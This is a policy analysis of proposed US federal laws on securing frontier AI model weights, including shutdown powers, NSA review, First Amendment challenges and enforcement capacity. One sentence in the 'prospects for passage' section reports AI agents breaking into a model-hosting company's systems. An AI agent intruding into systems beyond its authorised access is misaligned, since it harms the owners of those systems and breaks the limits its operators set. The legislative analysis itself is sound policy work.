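| Measure | Does it set a security standard for weights? | What developers must disclose or hand over | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly, through Commerce's minimum requirements | Security plan, audit reports, reports of theft | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
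| Great American AI Act | Relies on company frameworks and outside verifiers | Information about those frameworks | Discussion draft, June 2026; the FRONTIER Act took its place |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | No, only guidance and best practices | The weights themselves, to the NSA, at least 21 days before release | No cosponsors as of late August |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | No, it requires a working means of shutdown | Incident reports within 15 days | In House committee on 26 November |
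| American AI Security Act | No, the NSA reviews what the model can do | Access to the model and details of its training and testing | In House committees since November |
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | Yes, but only for AI that the Pentagon acquires | Whatever the contract requires | Law since December 2025 |

Obernolte and Trahan's earlier proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was much broader than the FRONTIER Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards. A summary of that draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan already used the terms "frontier AI framework" and "independent verification organization". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft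 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year preemption of state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, which works on outside auditing of AI companies, had concerns about the draft but called the FRONTIER Act the "strongest" AI safety proposal so far. Her statement, carried by Capitol Releases, praises the FRONTIER Act's narrower limits on states and strong auditing provisions.

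Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the Secure A.I. Development Act, which PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises. Developers would list each frontier model in a public registry and give the NSA's AI Security Center its weights and the software needed to run it. A company that did not comply would have seven days to withdraw the model before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day. The bill would also start a pilot programme, lasting at least three years, to share classified intelligence about threats to the AI supply chain with companies. This would put into law some of the help that NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, only offers. But developers would hand over the weights shortly before release, when thieves would already have had months to copy them from the developer.

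Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its system after a covered incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the model most worth stealing would apparently fall outside the bill. A shutdown order would not stop a stolen copy anyway, because the thief would run it on other machines.

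The American AI Security Act, from Representative Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would require the kind of review that the June executive order only requests. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could extend the evaluation by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The review would cover cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, which would show whether a model was worth stealing, but it would not test how hard the model was to steal.

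Congress could add a rule on weights to the annual defence bill, one of the few bills it passes nearly every year. Lau and colleagues describe the late-2026 fight over the next defence bill as being about chip exports. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them over the internet. This would make it harder for a Chinese lab to run a stolen model, but would not make the model harder to steal.

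### The prospects for passage

Congress had little time to finish any of these bills in 2026. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee session on the FRONTIER Act in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted the bill to include rules on containing models. By mid-September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the chance of action before the midterm elections essentially gone.

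According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Applied to weights, it would let a court or an agency compare a company's defences with those of a careful competitor, even if no regulation named a security level. It would also be less predictable for developers than a named level, because they might learn what counted as reasonable only after a theft.

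Bills still unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. A Senate bill in the previous Congress expired this way. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the new Congress, by Lau and colleagues' count. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is a respectable number for a technical bill but far short of a veto-proof majority. Warner may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, which would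 improve his bill's odds of getting a hearing.

### Whether Congress needs to legislate

People and companies that otherwise disagree are calling for a federal law. Conner, of the Center for American Progress, wants Congress to write the government's power to restrict models into statute, with public disclosure and court review. OpenAI has called for mandatory rules. Anthropic has asked for rules codified in regulation and has since taken its own draft to lawmakers. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has long wanted a national AI law, largely to displace state laws.

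The companies' support should count for less than it appears to. Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 all use the same figures to define catastrophic risk, 50 people or $1 billion. Large developers already have to meet rules of this type, so a federal version would cost them little, and one that replaced the state laws might save them money. Whether they backed a proposal to let the Commerce Department require SL4 would be a better test of their support.

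The supporters also disagree about whether states should be able to go further than federal law. Lieu said he would reject a bill that stopped them, while Cruz wants a federal law largely because it would set a single national rule. The issue has already divided the FRONTIER Act's two authors.

The White House thinks companies can police themselves, with existing law as a backstop. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump still opposed regulation. His administration has also opposed mild bills from its own party. In February it told the Utah Senate's majority leader that a Republican's frontier AI bill, which mostly required safety plans and incident reports, was "unfixable", and the bill died. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that new rules can protect incumbents from competition.

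Ferguson's point applies to rules in general, because a large company can afford the lawyers and auditors needed for compliance more easily than a start-up can. It applies less to a duty that begins at $1 billion of spending on AI development, because a company that can spend that much can pay for an audit. But if a strict security level required the smaller developers to pay for SL5 facilities, they might sell their businesses or stop training frontier models. Tying the required level to how dangerous a model is would reduce this problem but not remove it.

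The claim that existing law is enough is harder to defend for the security of model weights. The September accord contains no promise about guarding them that the FTC could enforce, and the administration wants to remove the state laws that do impose a duty to guard them.

A third group would rather presidents made more use of their existing powers, from Defense Production Act surveys to export licences, contracts and leases. This could start without a vote in Congress, which is an advantage if the threat grows within months. But these powers only let a president ask questions about a developer's own American servers, or set conditions on them in a deal the developer wants. A president who stretched the powers further would invite the argument that defeated the tariffs in *Learning Resources*, and a successor could drop any measures that survived in court.

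The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes the likely veto as a defence against heavy regulation, but argues that Congress should pass narrow legislation that curbs executive power over AI. The section of the FRONTIER Act that binds the President would partly do this. However, Congress could limit what a president can do to a model without requiring developers to protect it, or the reverse.

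### Free speech claims

A statute would settle the question of presidential authority, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Different parts of a bill would face very different challenges.

The duty to guard weights is the safest from a First Amendment challenge. A developer that keeps its weights secret isn't using them to communicate with anyone, so requiring it to secure them better restricts no expression. That reasoning doesn't apply to developers that want to publish their weights. The FRONTIER Act's duty covers only nonpublic weights, so it would not forbid publication, but an emergency order under the bill could, because the bill's definition of deployment includes letting others copy a model.

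In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld a ban on posting it online because the law was aimed at what the program did. The government would apply the same reasoning to weights. A publisher could reply that weights are more than a tool because researchers study them to learn how models work, but Mark and Scher doubt that most weights communicate ideas the way protected code does.

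A law requiring AI developers to publish security plans could be challenged as compelled speech. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that the government can usually make a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its services. Lower courts disagree about how far that rule extends beyond advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced them to take positions on disputed subjects. Requiring a company to disclose who can open a weights file and how the file is encrypted seems closer to what *Zauderer* allows. Requiring it to publish its opinion on whether its model might cause mass deaths is closer to the California law. Congress could avoid most of the First Amendment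 problem by having companies send their plans to an agency in confidence, but then the public would not see them.

The most serious objection is to the power to stop a model. Cato worries that officials could use it to silence a company whose model gives answers they dislike, and wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If higher courts disagree, an order taking a model offline would look like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to bring their decisions before a judge promptly.

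The FRONTIER Act is vulnerable here because it bars most court challenges while a provisional order is in effect. It makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. A developer who accepts the law but thinks a particular order punishes its model's political answers does not clearly fit that exception, and might have to wait up to 45 days to sue. Sponsors could fix this by letting courts hear constitutional challenges to individual orders immediately. If a judge struck down the emergency power, the duty to protect weights would probably survive, because courts normally leave the rest of a statute standing.

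### Inspectors, deadlines and extra copies

A law that imposes security duties also needs people who can enforce them. The FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary incident reports to review, verifiers to license, and summaries of internal risks from large developers about every three months. It provides no money for this work except fees that cover the cost of the company register. Outside verifiers would do much of the technical work, but they must be independent of the AI industry and also understand how foreign intelligence services break into networks. Few such people exist, and the bill requires an annual government report on whether there are enough verifiers, which suggests that a shortage was expected. Gottheimer argues that outside testers also lack the security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a handicap for weight security because much of the evidence about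 who is trying to steal models is classified.

The bills would build expertise in different agencies. The FRONTIER Act would use the Commerce Department, the AI Kill Switch Act would use Homeland Security, and the bills from Warner and Gottheimer rely on the NSA. The NSA knows the most about how states steal secrets but has little experience regulating private companies, while Commerce has more regulatory experience but knows less about state theft. If Congress passed more than one of these bills, a developer would have several regulators, none with a complete picture of its security.

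The deadlines are also ambitious. Commerce would have 180 days to propose minimum requirements, take comments and issue the final version, along with regulations on verifiers and on changes to models. TSA, which already had a security programme and staff, had not finished its pipeline rule two years after proposing it. Large developers would have to publish a framework after a year even if the requirements were not ready, so a delay would leave them writing their own standards, as they do under state law. Verification would take longer still, because a very large developer would not have to hire a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for clients. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027 and Commerce met every deadline, the first assessments could fall due in the second half of 2028.

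Giving the NSA a copy of every frontier model, as Warner's bill requires, could let a spy steal the industry's best models from one place instead of having to break into each developer separately. The NSA protects secrets better than almost any company, but it has lost some of its own. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the agency, and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which hit hospitals in Britain. A leaked model would be harder to contain than a leaked hacking tool, because companies can patch the flaw a tool exploits but can't stop people from using a stolen model that way.

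Testers do not always need a copy of the weights. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require auditors to work on their premises and forbid them to remove anything. NSA testers could work under similar rules, on machines the developer controls. However, the developer might see what they tried, and some tests might need the agency's own classified computers. Congress could allow a copy in those cases and require officials to delete it afterwards, which would at least limit the number of places where a thief could find the weights.
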